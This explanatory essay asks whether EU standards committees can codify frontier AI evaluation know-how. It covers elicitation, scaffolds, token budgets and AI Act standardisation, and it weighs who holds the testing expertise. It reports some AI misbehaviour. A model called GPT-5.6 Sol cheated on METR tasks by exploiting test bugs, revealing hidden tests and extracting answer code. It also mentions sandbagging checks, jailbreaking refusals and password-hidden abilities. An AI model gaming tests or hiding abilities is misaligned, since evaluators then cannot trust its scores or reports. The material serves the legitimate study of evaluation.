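# Frontier AI evaluation expertise and whether standards bodies can codify it

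## Frontier evaluations, standards committees and the argument to be tested

Frontier AI evaluation is the testing of the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, for abilities that could do severe harm. The category keeps changing, since a model that leads the field one year may be ordinary the next. A few AI developers, government institutes and specialist organisations do most of the testing, and they publish only part of what they know about doing it well. Legislators, above all in the European Union, have passed laws that rely on standardised test methods, which in Europe usually come from committees that work by consensus. Whether such a committee can codify a practice that most of its members have never seen is an open question, and it matters in practice because European law attaches consequences to what the committee writes.

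### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack or making a weapon. In a common type of cyber test, the testers build a small simulated company network, leave a weakness in it and hide a string of text on one of the machines. They connect the model to a command line, tell it to find the string, and let it work until it succeeds or uses up a fixed budget. They repeat this many times and report the share of runs in which the model succeeded. Weapons tests need a different design because the testers don't want a weapon to be made. They may instead ask the model expert questions, or compare how well people do on a harmless stand-in task with and without its help.

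An evaluation's result depends heavily on the testers. They choose the scaffold (or harness), the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. They also write the prompts, decide how many attempts to allow, and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks. This work of getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation. Suppose one team sees a model succeed in two runs out of ten, and a second team, with a better scaffold and a larger budget, sees it succeed in seven. The first team reported its own runs correctly but badly understated what the model can do. The difference between a model's test performance and what it could do with better elicitation is the elicitation gap. Nobody can measure this gap directly. A team learns that it had one when somebody else gets better results, and until then a failed test may mean only that the testers stopped too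 soon.

Good elicitation is a skill, and part of it is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people have not written down or cannot fully write down.

Developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Government institutes also run them, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISSI, a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology previously called CAISI and the US AI Safety Institute. Other organisations, such as the Californian non-profit METR, act as third-party evaluators, testing models or checking developers' tests. Government institutes and third-party evaluators both need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its public release.

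### How a European standard acquires legal force

A technical standard is a document that specifies how to make, measure or manage something, so that strangers can rely on the same result. In a consensus standard, a committee of interested parties has agreed on the text, with no sustained opposition to its substance. This doesn't require unanimity, and it doesn't guarantee that the text is right, since members may let a clause pass because it places no burden on them.

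Most standards are voluntary, but EU product law gives some of them more weight than they have in much of the world. Legislators write fairly short "essential requirements" into the law and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, works this way for the systems it classes as high-risk.

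The procedure begins with a standardisation request, a formal decision in which the Commission names the legal requirements that the standards should cover. The Commission sent the AI request to the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, which were free to refuse it but accepted. Their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, set up in June 2021, took on the drafting. Experts join the committee through their own country's standards body. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) mentions participants from more than 20 countries, including firms, researchers, consumer representatives and NGOs. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers. According to the Commission's guidance on AI standards, they do not draft, but they watch for departures from the aims of the Act and try to catch faults early.

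The national bodies put the drafts out for public comment, and CEN and CENELEC adopt the final text. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, they adopted EN 18286, which covers AI providers' internal quality procedures, on 12 July 2026. Adoption alone has no special legal effect. The Commission must first assess whether the standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union.

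That citation gives the standard a presumption of conformity, which means the law presumes that whoever follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, meaning that an authority that doubts a company's compliance has to disprove it. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act. A company may still comply in another way, but then it has to show that it meets the requirements.

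A poor standard therefore does more damage inside this system than outside it. Weak voluntary guidance misleads the people who trust it, but a weak harmonised standard also puts the regulator at a disadvantage, because a company that followed it is presumed to have complied.

The drafters also face demands about form. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's science service, advises that a document of mere guidance and recommendations cannot support the presumption, and that standards should describe processes, techniques and methods precisely enough to be verified. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards, and The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* describes a Commission proposal that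 would write free access into the rules. A committee could therefore hardly put a sensitive test method into a harmonised standard and expect to control who reads it. The drafting stage is less open, and the European Ombudsman (2026), in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, pressed the Commission on that point in late November.

### What the Commission has requested so far

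The Commission made its first AI request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and revised it in June 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the two requests M/593 and "its Amendment M/613", although the later decision formally repeals and replaces the earlier one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) keeps the same scope and mainly sets new deadlines and aligns the request with the final wording of the Act.

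Both requests are aimed at high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk mainly because of its use, such as software that ranks job applicants or diagnostic software in a medical device. The 2025 decision lists ten areas: risk management, data governance, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. They correspond to Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act. Some of these headings could mislead a reader who comes from frontier testing. "Cybersecurity" here means protecting the AI system from attackers, not how well the system could attack others. "Accuracy" means how well a system performs the task it was designed for, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation looks largely for abilities that nobody set out to build.

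The Joint Research Centre states that the request leaves out the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. It adds that the standards should still work for a high-risk system that contains such a model, so JTC 21 cannot ignore these models altogether. But the committee's task is to write standards for the finished system in its intended use. Even this narrower work has run late. Partly for that reason, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

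### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

In the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, Article 53 puts duties on every provider, chiefly about documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, carry out and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks they find. Much of the European demand for a standard on frontier evaluation comes from Article 55, because no harmonised standard yet supplies the protocols it requires.

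The AI Act does allow for a harmonised standard on general-purpose models. *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, in ai-act-law.eu's consolidated text, extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models that follow a cited harmonised standard, as far as the standard covers the duties in question. It also requires the Commission to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay" for all the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the duties on general-purpose models. The qualifying words seem to leave the Commission some room over whether and when to act.

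The Commission appears not to have requested standards for general-purpose models as of early December 2026. The lack of a public record is weaker evidence than a Commission statement would be, but it fits what is known of the Commission's plans. In *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that the Commission meant to try out the existing Code of Practice first and base standards on that experience. He reported that companies might wait until at least 2030 for legal certainty.

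The Code of Practice is a voluntary EU code that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts wrote it in a process open to many interested parties, and it was published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. It contains the evaluation duties, which include red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave), adversarial testing and simulations, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed the Code as adequate. According to the Commission, signatories may therefore rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Articles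 53 and 55, but a company that opts out of a chapter loses that benefit for the matters the chapter covers.

The Code therefore fills the role of a standard, but with less legal force. Under recital 41 of the EU's 2026 amendment, codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. For that reason, the amendment drops the earlier provision that let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, which is a binding measure. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking the AI Board's opinion into account, and publishes the result. A signatory has a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the authority does not presume that the argument is sound.

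The duties already apply, and the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. On 29 August its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered model safety and independent external evaluations. Companies therefore have to answer questions about their testing before any harmonised standard defines adequate testing.

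### The argument

The pressure to write such a standard is therefore easy to understand. The case that a consensus committee cannot write it well at present has four steps:

1. A few organisations hold the know-how of frontier evaluation.
2. Most of that know-how is not public.
3. A committee can codify only what its members can see or check.
4. So a committee cannot yet write a sound standard for frontier evaluation.

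Counting the firms that sell AI testing would not settle whether few organisations hold the know-how, because the claim is about skill. The claim would be false if teams at universities or ordinary security companies regularly found as much in a given model as the established evaluators do. The teams would need similar budgets and similar access to the model, since an outside team could otherwise do worse for reasons unrelated to skill. If restricted access is the reason, the shortage is of access rather than skill, and a developer or a government could grant access without training anyone.

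Reproduction is the natural test of how much evaluation know-how is public. If a competent outsider can come close to an insider's result using published papers, open-source tools and developers' reports, then enough of the know-how is public, whatever else stays private. The number of publications is poor evidence, because a long report can omit the choices that determined the result. The kind of information withheld also matters. A developer may keep its test questions private so that future models cannot train on them, yet publish everything a standards committee would need to know about the method.

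The argument depends most on its third step. One could refute it by finding a sound standard from another field whose committee could not inspect the knowledge behind it, or by finding a reliable check that works from the outside. In a proficiency test, for instance, an organiser gives a testing team samples whose true properties the organiser knows and the team does not, and judges the team by its answers. If something similar works for AI evaluators, a committee could require good results without prescribing a method. The European Commission describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", which at least makes room for this. People who hold the knowledge might also sit on the committee. That would count against the third step only if they were free to share what they know, or if the other members could judge what they proposed.

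In the conclusion, "sound" could reasonably mean that a competent team following the standard would seldom miss a dangerous ability that the best teams would find. Someone could accept all three premises and still dispute the conclusion by showing that much of a useful standard, such as its rules on record-keeping, does not depend on the hidden know-how. The word "yet" also matters, because a European standard takes six years on average, and the proposal that The Brussels Times describes aims for four. In that time, a committee might learn what it could not see at the start, but its early chapters might also go out of date.

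The conclusion could also be true because few evaluation methods are settled enough to write down, which has little to do with secrecy. In its request for high-risk standards, the European Commission ties them to a "state of the art" based on consolidated findings and accepted good practice, which it notes need not include research "still in an experimental stage". If a future request on general-purpose models used the same definition, a committee with full access to every laboratory might still find little it could codify. Evidence that the leading evaluators disagree about method would support this explanation, and publishing more would not by itself solve the problem.

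## What skilled evaluators know that a test description leaves out

A report on a dangerous-capability evaluation usually describes the tasks, the scoring rule and the danger the testers had in mind. Another team can have all of this and still get a much lower score from the same model. If that team also had the same access, the same budget and ordinary luck, it lacked elicitation know-how, which is the knowledge a team uses to bring a model's score on a given set of tasks close to the highest the model could reach.

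Testers often also withhold the test questions, the scoring rule and the threat model, which are easy to confuse with this know-how. An outsider who got hold of the test questions would know what the model has to do, but not how to get it to do it. The scoring rule defines success, for example that a run succeeds only if the model submits the hidden string. The threat model describes who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, companies work out their threat scenarios with outside experts and then design evaluations to fit them.

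The threat model determines how much elicitation effort is relevant. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. A team that has a lone beginner in mind may stop at good prompts, while a team that worries about a hostile state has reason to spend months on the scaffold. But a team that has settled on a threat model still has to work out how to do the elicitation.

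### One evaluation, step by step

A team with two weeks to find out how well an unreleased model can break into computer networks would first choose tasks from several areas of cyber work. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) reports that performance can vary greatly between areas, so a low score in one doesn't show that the model would be little help in the others. The team would then divide the tasks into a development set for trying out prompts and tools and a test set saved for the final score, because tuning on the tasks that later count would overstate the model's ability.

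Splitting tasks into development and test sets is standard practice in machine learning and easy to write down. Picking the development tasks is harder, since they have to resemble the test tasks closely enough for what the team learns to apply to both. If the development score is far above the test score, the team has probably tuned its setup to the quirks of the development tasks. METR (2024) lists such a gap as a warning sign in its example guidelines for elicitation.

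The team also needs a version of the model that will attempt the work. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the public version may measure only the refusals, which a determined attacker might bypass or train away. The simplest solution is for the developer to supply a version without those safeguards. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version as well as the final one. A team without such access has to find prompts that defeat the safeguards, known as jailbreaking, or train the refusals out. Even with a special version, someone has to judge whether it is otherwise the same model and whether any refusals remain. Developers in the Frontier Model Forum also check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, because a team can't tell from a low score alone whether the model refused,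 sandbagged or lacked the ability.

Then the team builds the scaffold. In a common design called ReAct, the model writes out some reasoning, calls a tool such as a command line, reads the result, and repeats. The team has to choose the tools and describe them to the model, write the standing instructions, and decide how much of its own earlier reasoning the model sees. It also has to plan for when the record of the work exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once. Copying an earlier scaffold is risky because, as UK AISI found, methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft". Government institutes have begun to write down their shared practices, but the best-practice document their international measurement network, NAAIMES (2026), issued in July leaves scaffold design to other documents, including one by NIST and one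 by METR.

The team then sets a budget, which evaluators mostly count in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It also decides how many attempts the model gets and whether to tell it when an answer is wrong. In a cyber test this feedback is fairly realistic, since an intruder usually knows whether a break-in has worked. On a question with a short answer, it could let the model keep guessing until it is right. A budget that is too small cuts off the hardest tasks first, because they take the most work. The team may not notice, since a run that hits the cap counts as a failure like any other.

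After the first runs, the team reads the transcripts, which are full logs of what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned, because a pass rate can hide why a model failed. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted each of 71 cyber tasks ten times. One model didn't engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It typed its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts, and the scoring software received each refusal as a wrong answer. The researchers concluded that they couldn't comment on whether the model could solve the tasks it hadn't tried. Other models gave up by declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help.

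Nobody can closely read thousands of logs when many exceed 10,000 words. The AISI researchers first read a sample of failed runs by hand, noted suspected problems, and then wrote searches to count how often each one occurred. This works well once someone suspects the right problem. Software can do some of the counting, and CAISI has built a tool that searches its past transcripts for cheating by AI agents.

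The team then has to sort the failures it finds in the transcripts. METR's guidelines distinguish spurious failures, which are unrelated to the model's underlying ability and could be fixed with a bit more elicitation, from real failures, which reflect a limit of the model. A failure is spurious if, for example, a bug cuts off the task instructions, or the agent submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. METR recommends fixing such failures wherever they occur, including on the test set. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical point, and the team may try to fix it only on the development tasks. METR also describes "tradeoffs", where a fix exists but might do harm on other tasks. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, and telling it to hurry would help on that task but might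 make it careless on others.

METR treats a behavioural failure as spurious if an attentive person who knows nothing about the subject could spot and correct it, and if the same mistake keeps recurring in the same direction. Other failures are harder to classify. A model that abandons a task early may have reached its limit, or it may have a bad habit that one more sentence in the prompt would fix. AISI's researchers admit that they couldn't tell from their transcript data which of the problems they found could have been fixed by different prompting or a different scaffold.

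Finally, the team has to decide when to stop. Software can largely determine how many times to repeat each task before the average is precise enough. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps an evaluation running where the uncertainty is high and ends it where the estimate has settled. The team also has to decide when to stop improving the setup. METR's rule is to keep working on the development set until no spurious failures remain and the team has dealt with all the major types of failure, or at least with the five most important causes if new kinds keep appearing. The team then declares that it doesn't think another team could improve much on its score.

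That declaration is a judgement about what strangers could do, and METR suggests checking it afterwards by having another team try. Crowdsourced elicitation does this with many teams at once. In 2024 METR hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation by its rules and called the rules "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". AISI wrote in the same year that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker could.

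### How much these choices move the result

UK AISI cites research estimating that elicitation improves a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power, a broad average over many techniques. In cyber work for UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a team spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model without changing the model itself. They altered the command-line tool, the standing instructions and the way the agent handled long tasks. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and the improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the original needed.

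It is unclear how well this gain would hold on fresh tasks. The main text reports it for the development set, but the chart note mentions a separate development set for tuning. If the team measured the gain on the tasks it had tuned on, the true figure is probably lower. Still, the comparison was with the institute's previous best scaffold, so an experienced government team with purpose-built tasks had missed an improvement that took two weeks of concentrated work to find. A newcomer would presumably start with a weaker scaffold.

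Scaffolds have made an even larger difference in software engineering. AISI used SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems, to compare models in a minimal scaffold with the strongest agents that outside developers had built. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The difference has since shrunk, and AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy to measure their effect.

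Larger budgets can have a similar effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, all with the same scaffold, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model had ten attempts at each of 398 tasks, five with feedback on whether its answer was correct and five with confirmation only that the answer had been saved, for a total of 23,880 runs. The researchers allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, roughly ten to a thousand times the usual limits, and up to 999 submissions. When a run grew too long for the model to take in, the scaffold replaced the early part with the model's own summary.

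More tokens helped a great deal on some benchmarks, including the mathematical one, but hardly at all on the medical one. Repeated submission helped on every benchmark. Feedback on correctness mattered most for the expert-knowledge questions and one of the two software benchmarks. Spreading the budget over many short attempts worked best on questions that a model can answer without tools, and worst on tasks that require working step by step in a computer environment. So a standard could require a large budget, but on this evidence it couldn't specify one best way to use it. The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple, so their gains are a lower bound on what a more determined team might get.

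Newer models usually gained more from larger token budgets. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The institute also estimates the longest task a model can complete with an 80% chance of success, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For the best current models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A token cap that was harmless when a committee chose it could therefore increasingly understate what newer models can do.

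UK AISI still uses the 2.5-million cap with a simple scaffold for some purposes. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but the setup lets it compare models and calculate the task lengths at all. This is a reasonable choice for tracking progress but a bad one for deciding whether a model is dangerous. Any team with enough money can raise a cap, but it takes know-how to recognise that a familiar cap has become misleading. The institute and the security firm Irregular had to run the expensive tests described in UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* before they could tell others.

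A striking recent case comes from outside dangerous-capability testing. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules players must work out without instructions, and ordinary people can solve all of them. In September 2026 its organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long records. The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

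The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is just as clear when the setting is the same. At the "high" setting, the model scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Across settings, Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, while Provider Adapter scores never fell below 96.7%. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, so higher spending doesn't explain it. ARC Prize now publishes both figures because it thinks they serve different purposes. The Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, and the Provider Adapter gives an idea of how well a model does with the tools its developer made for it. A safety evaluator needs the second figure, because an attacker would have no reason to stick to a standard harness.

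Testers' choices can also raise a result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case it packed code into its draft submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually marks such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

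A committee could settle the rule for scoring cheating in one sentence, but evaluators would still need to know the task well enough to recognise when a model took a forbidden route. METR says the result depended heavily on how cheating was detected as well as how it was scored. It also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats. A second team using the same scoring rule could therefore get a different number because it missed some of the cheating or because its instructions provoked less of it.

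Nobody can directly measure an ordinary model's elicitation gap, so researchers have created models whose ceiling they know. For *The Elicitation Game*, a team trained language models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring the abilities out without it. According to a summary of the paper, further training worked best. Showing the model a few worked examples, or writing the opening words of its answer for it, worked moderately well. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs, didn't work. The researchers planted these hidden abilities, and natural ones may behave differently. The result still matters in practice because further training requires a form of access that AISI says it often doesn't have.

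### Tacit knowledge, and knowledge that nobody has written down

A skill may be possible to write down, but the philosopher and former chemist Michael Polanyi made the classic case that some knowledge resists description. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". We recognise a familiar face among thousands and can't say how. Polanyi thought this was normal, and that skilled scientific work also relied on it. Someone attending to the whole relies on details that they can't list at the same time, and often can't list afterwards either.

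In "The TEA Set" (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins looked for such knowledge among physicists trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, whose design had already been published. None of those he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone. Every successful builder had got help from somebody who had already made one work. Help from people who had only read about the laser, or had failed to build one, was not enough. Even contact with an expert who was willing to share everything didn't guarantee success.

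One detail from this research is particularly relevant to AI. A certain wire in the laser had to be short. Builders who copied a working laser tended to copy the short wire too, even though neither they nor their teachers knew yet that its length mattered. This knowledge was tacit until somebody worked it out, and then it fitted into a single sentence.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge that people tend to lump together. The first could in principle be written down, but stays tacit because people keep secrets, don't realise what the other person needs to hear, or don't know that something matters. The second depends on the body, such as keeping one's balance on a bicycle. A rider who has had the physics explained can still fall off. Collins thought the third, collective knowledge, was the hardest to describe. People acquire it by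 living or working within a group, and it includes a sense of what counts as a sensible exception to a rule.

Elicitation takes very little physical skill. A laser builder had to turn a diagram into a physical object, and much could go wrong in the process. A scaffold is software, its prompts are text, and a transcript records every command. Any successful setup can therefore be made completely explicit, and another team with the files can copy it exactly. UK AISI has published its evaluation software, Inspect, and in June 2026 it released further parts of the system behind its tests. The difficulty begins with a new model, when the old setup works less well and somebody has to find out what to change.

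Much of what skilled evaluators know is unwritten. Before METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a guide for outside assessors on how to set up Codex, the company's own harness. The guide shows that a developer can write down at least part of what it knows about a model. AISI's elicitation protocol is a broader attempt, a checklist that the institute's science-of-evaluation team wrote so that AISI's testing groups would work in the same way. It covers experimental design, such as setting a baseline and running a pilot study first, and requires researchers to report failed ideas as well as successful ones. It also gives advice on prompts and scaffolds, including how to detect and fix the worst failures.

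The institute treats the more intuitive or creative parts of the checklist as "evolving norms", which a working group looks after and staff revise as they gain experience. This looks like Collins's collective knowledge. Whether a failure has an "obvious fix" or a team has made a "good-faith best effort", to use METR's phrases, depends on what competent evaluators currently regard as obvious or sufficient. A committee could define these phrases, but applying the definitions would take further judgement, and the standard of competence shifts every few months.

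Arguably, none of this knowledge is tacit in principle. One of METR's signs that a behavioural failure is spurious is that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could learn to identify such failures with high accuracy. If that is right, people could pass on the skill through labelled examples even when they can't state a rule, and a standard could include annotated transcripts. METR based the suggestion on experience and hadn't tested it experimentally. Examples from old models would also have the same weakness as old scaffolds, so somebody would have to keep labelling new ones.

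### A team that follows the protocol and scores lower

A team may follow every instruction in a published protocol and still score well below the team that wrote it, even with the same model, tasks, scoring rule and budget. Chance could explain a small difference, because testers often run only five or ten attempts per task. If the difference is large, the protocol may have left out a setting that mattered. It may have included an instruction that both teams followed with different results, such as METR's call for the "best available scaffolding". Or the team that wrote the protocol may have done something useful without knowing it, as the laser builders did.

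No published experiment seems to have tested exactly this case, but an episode in the summer of 2026 comes close. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes researchers' puzzlement when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the puzzle games, since it had beaten much more elaborate games elsewhere. The official harness was working as its designers intended. When the researchers examined the model's attempts, they saw that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

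The researchers switched on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it as the official harness did. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's later result for GPT-6 Astra, using a harness with the same two features, makes the explanation much more credible.

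Either setting would fit into one line of a protocol, so this knowledge was unwritten but not tacit in Polanyi's sense. OpenAI says that low scores on a public benchmark had surprised it before, and that it had traced them to a generic harness that dropped the reasoning. The lesson was available but hadn't reached the people who needed it. Knowing when to suspect the harness is harder to put into a protocol. OpenAI's researchers had a strong sense of how well their model should do, so 7.8% looked wrong to them. A team that knew the model less well might have accepted the score and reported that the model was weak.

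Published descriptions can spread mistakes in test design. In AISI's transcript study, the scaffold passed the model its earlier messages but not its earlier reasoning, which the researchers disclosed in the note to a diagram. Anyone who copied the design would have copied that choice too. Whether it hurt those models' performance is unknown. The same study shows that testers can follow an instruction without getting the intended effect. They set the reasoning mode to "high" for every model that had one, which would have satisfied a checklist, but two models from one developer barely used it.

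When two teams follow the same protocol and get different scores, they can test whether the missing knowledge is unwritten or tacit by trying to close the gap. They compare transcripts and look for what the higher-scoring team did differently. If they can then add a sentence to the protocol, and a third team gets the higher score by following it, the knowledge was merely unwritten. If the lower-scoring team succeeds only after working beside someone from the other team for a few weeks, the knowledge is tacit for now, as it was with the lasers. Comparing transcripts may also show that the lower score was the right one. A team that caught all the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol would report a far shorter time horizon than a team that caught none, and would look less skilful because it was more careful. Collins called a general form of this difficulty the experimenter's regress.

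A standard could try to avoid the problem by telling testers to use whatever settings the developer recommends. That would have worked in the ARC-AGI-3 case, but it would make the standard depend on a document that the developer writes, can change at any time and might have reasons to leave incomplete. The alternative is to require the search itself. METR's guidelines already ask evaluators to account for every failed test run, to try the whole procedure on a well-understood reference model and, ideally, to let another team attempt to beat the result. A committee could adopt these requirements today without any secret knowledge. However, two teams could satisfy them all on the same model, and one might notice the missing reasoning while the other blamed the model for the failures.

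## Where the expertise sits

Whether a team notices a broken harness depends partly on how many models and harnesses it has worked with. To get that experience, a team needs skilled staff, unreleased models to test, and versions of those models that don't refuse. It also needs computing power, information about real threats, and somewhere to run dangerous tests safely. Developers, governments and outside specialists have very different shares of these resources, so the claim that a few organisations hold the know-how could be true of access to models, for example, but false of software.

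### Staff and money

Britain built its testing team quickly. When UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, joined the government in June 2023, his department had one AI researcher. By May 2024, UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. It has since reported over 100 technical staff, but on a page that predates its present director, Henry de Zoete, so the number may have changed.

Much of AISI's skill came with the people it hired. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and a former interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis credits the institute's hires from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories with helping to win the companies' trust. Collins's laser builders similarly got their know-how from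 people who had already done the work. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has hired these people while paying less than the private sector.

The speed of this growth is evidence that organizations other than developers can acquire the know-how. A government with money and political support went from almost nothing to testing unreleased models within about a year. But it did so by hiring from a small pool of people, many of whom the developers also wanted, and it's unclear how many other countries could do the same. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with similar institutes, some of which had British help to start. They also credit the wider British assurance industry with 12,500 jobs, but these range from model evaluation to verification technology, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people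 can elicit a frontier model's dangerous abilities.

Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* reports that the British government gave AISI £240 million in 2025 and that the institute's annual budget is about £66 million. The column puts the equivalent American agency's budget at $10 million a year, roughly a ninth as much at current exchange rates. In October the British government promised AISI another £120 million, as well as £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

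Developers seldom report what they spend on testing separately from the rest of their research, so their spending is hard to compare with these budgets. Their advantage is clearer in staff and access, since they employ the people who trained the model and can work on it for months before outsiders see it.

Staff numbers matter more for an outside team because it has to finish its work within the time the developer allows. In 2024 UK AISI described three levels of testing. Light, automated testing takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and the report. If the results look worrying, staff spend another one to two weeks on elicitation tailored to the model, reading individual successes and failures and bringing in some experts. After a big jump in ability, the institute may add several weeks of full expert testing and studies of how much the model helps people. Only light testing can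 cover many areas at once, so a team with few experts may have to choose which worrying result to follow up.

UK AISI reported in November 2024 that its first sets of tests had taken thousands of hours to build. Specialist evaluators avoid some of this work by testing for fewer things. METR focuses on whether models can act and copy themselves without human help, and the London firm Apollo Research focuses on whether models deceive people and pursue hidden aims.

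### Access to models, and the autumn of 2026

Developers have every version of their own models, including versions without refusals, and everyone else needs their permission for that access. When Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous for general release, AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge its safety, according to CEPA. Even AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model.

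That weakness became visible in September 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only, and AISI had not tested it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, although similar American bodies did get access. De Zoete wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had told AISI no organisation outside the United States had the model. The letter also confirmed that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the exclusion then appeared limited to one company and one model.

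On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until American authorities had examined them. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, because the companies were American. Neither company had answered ITPro's request for confirmation when its article appeared. The reported request would delay British access, not end it, but testers who have to wait may get a model too late to influence its release.

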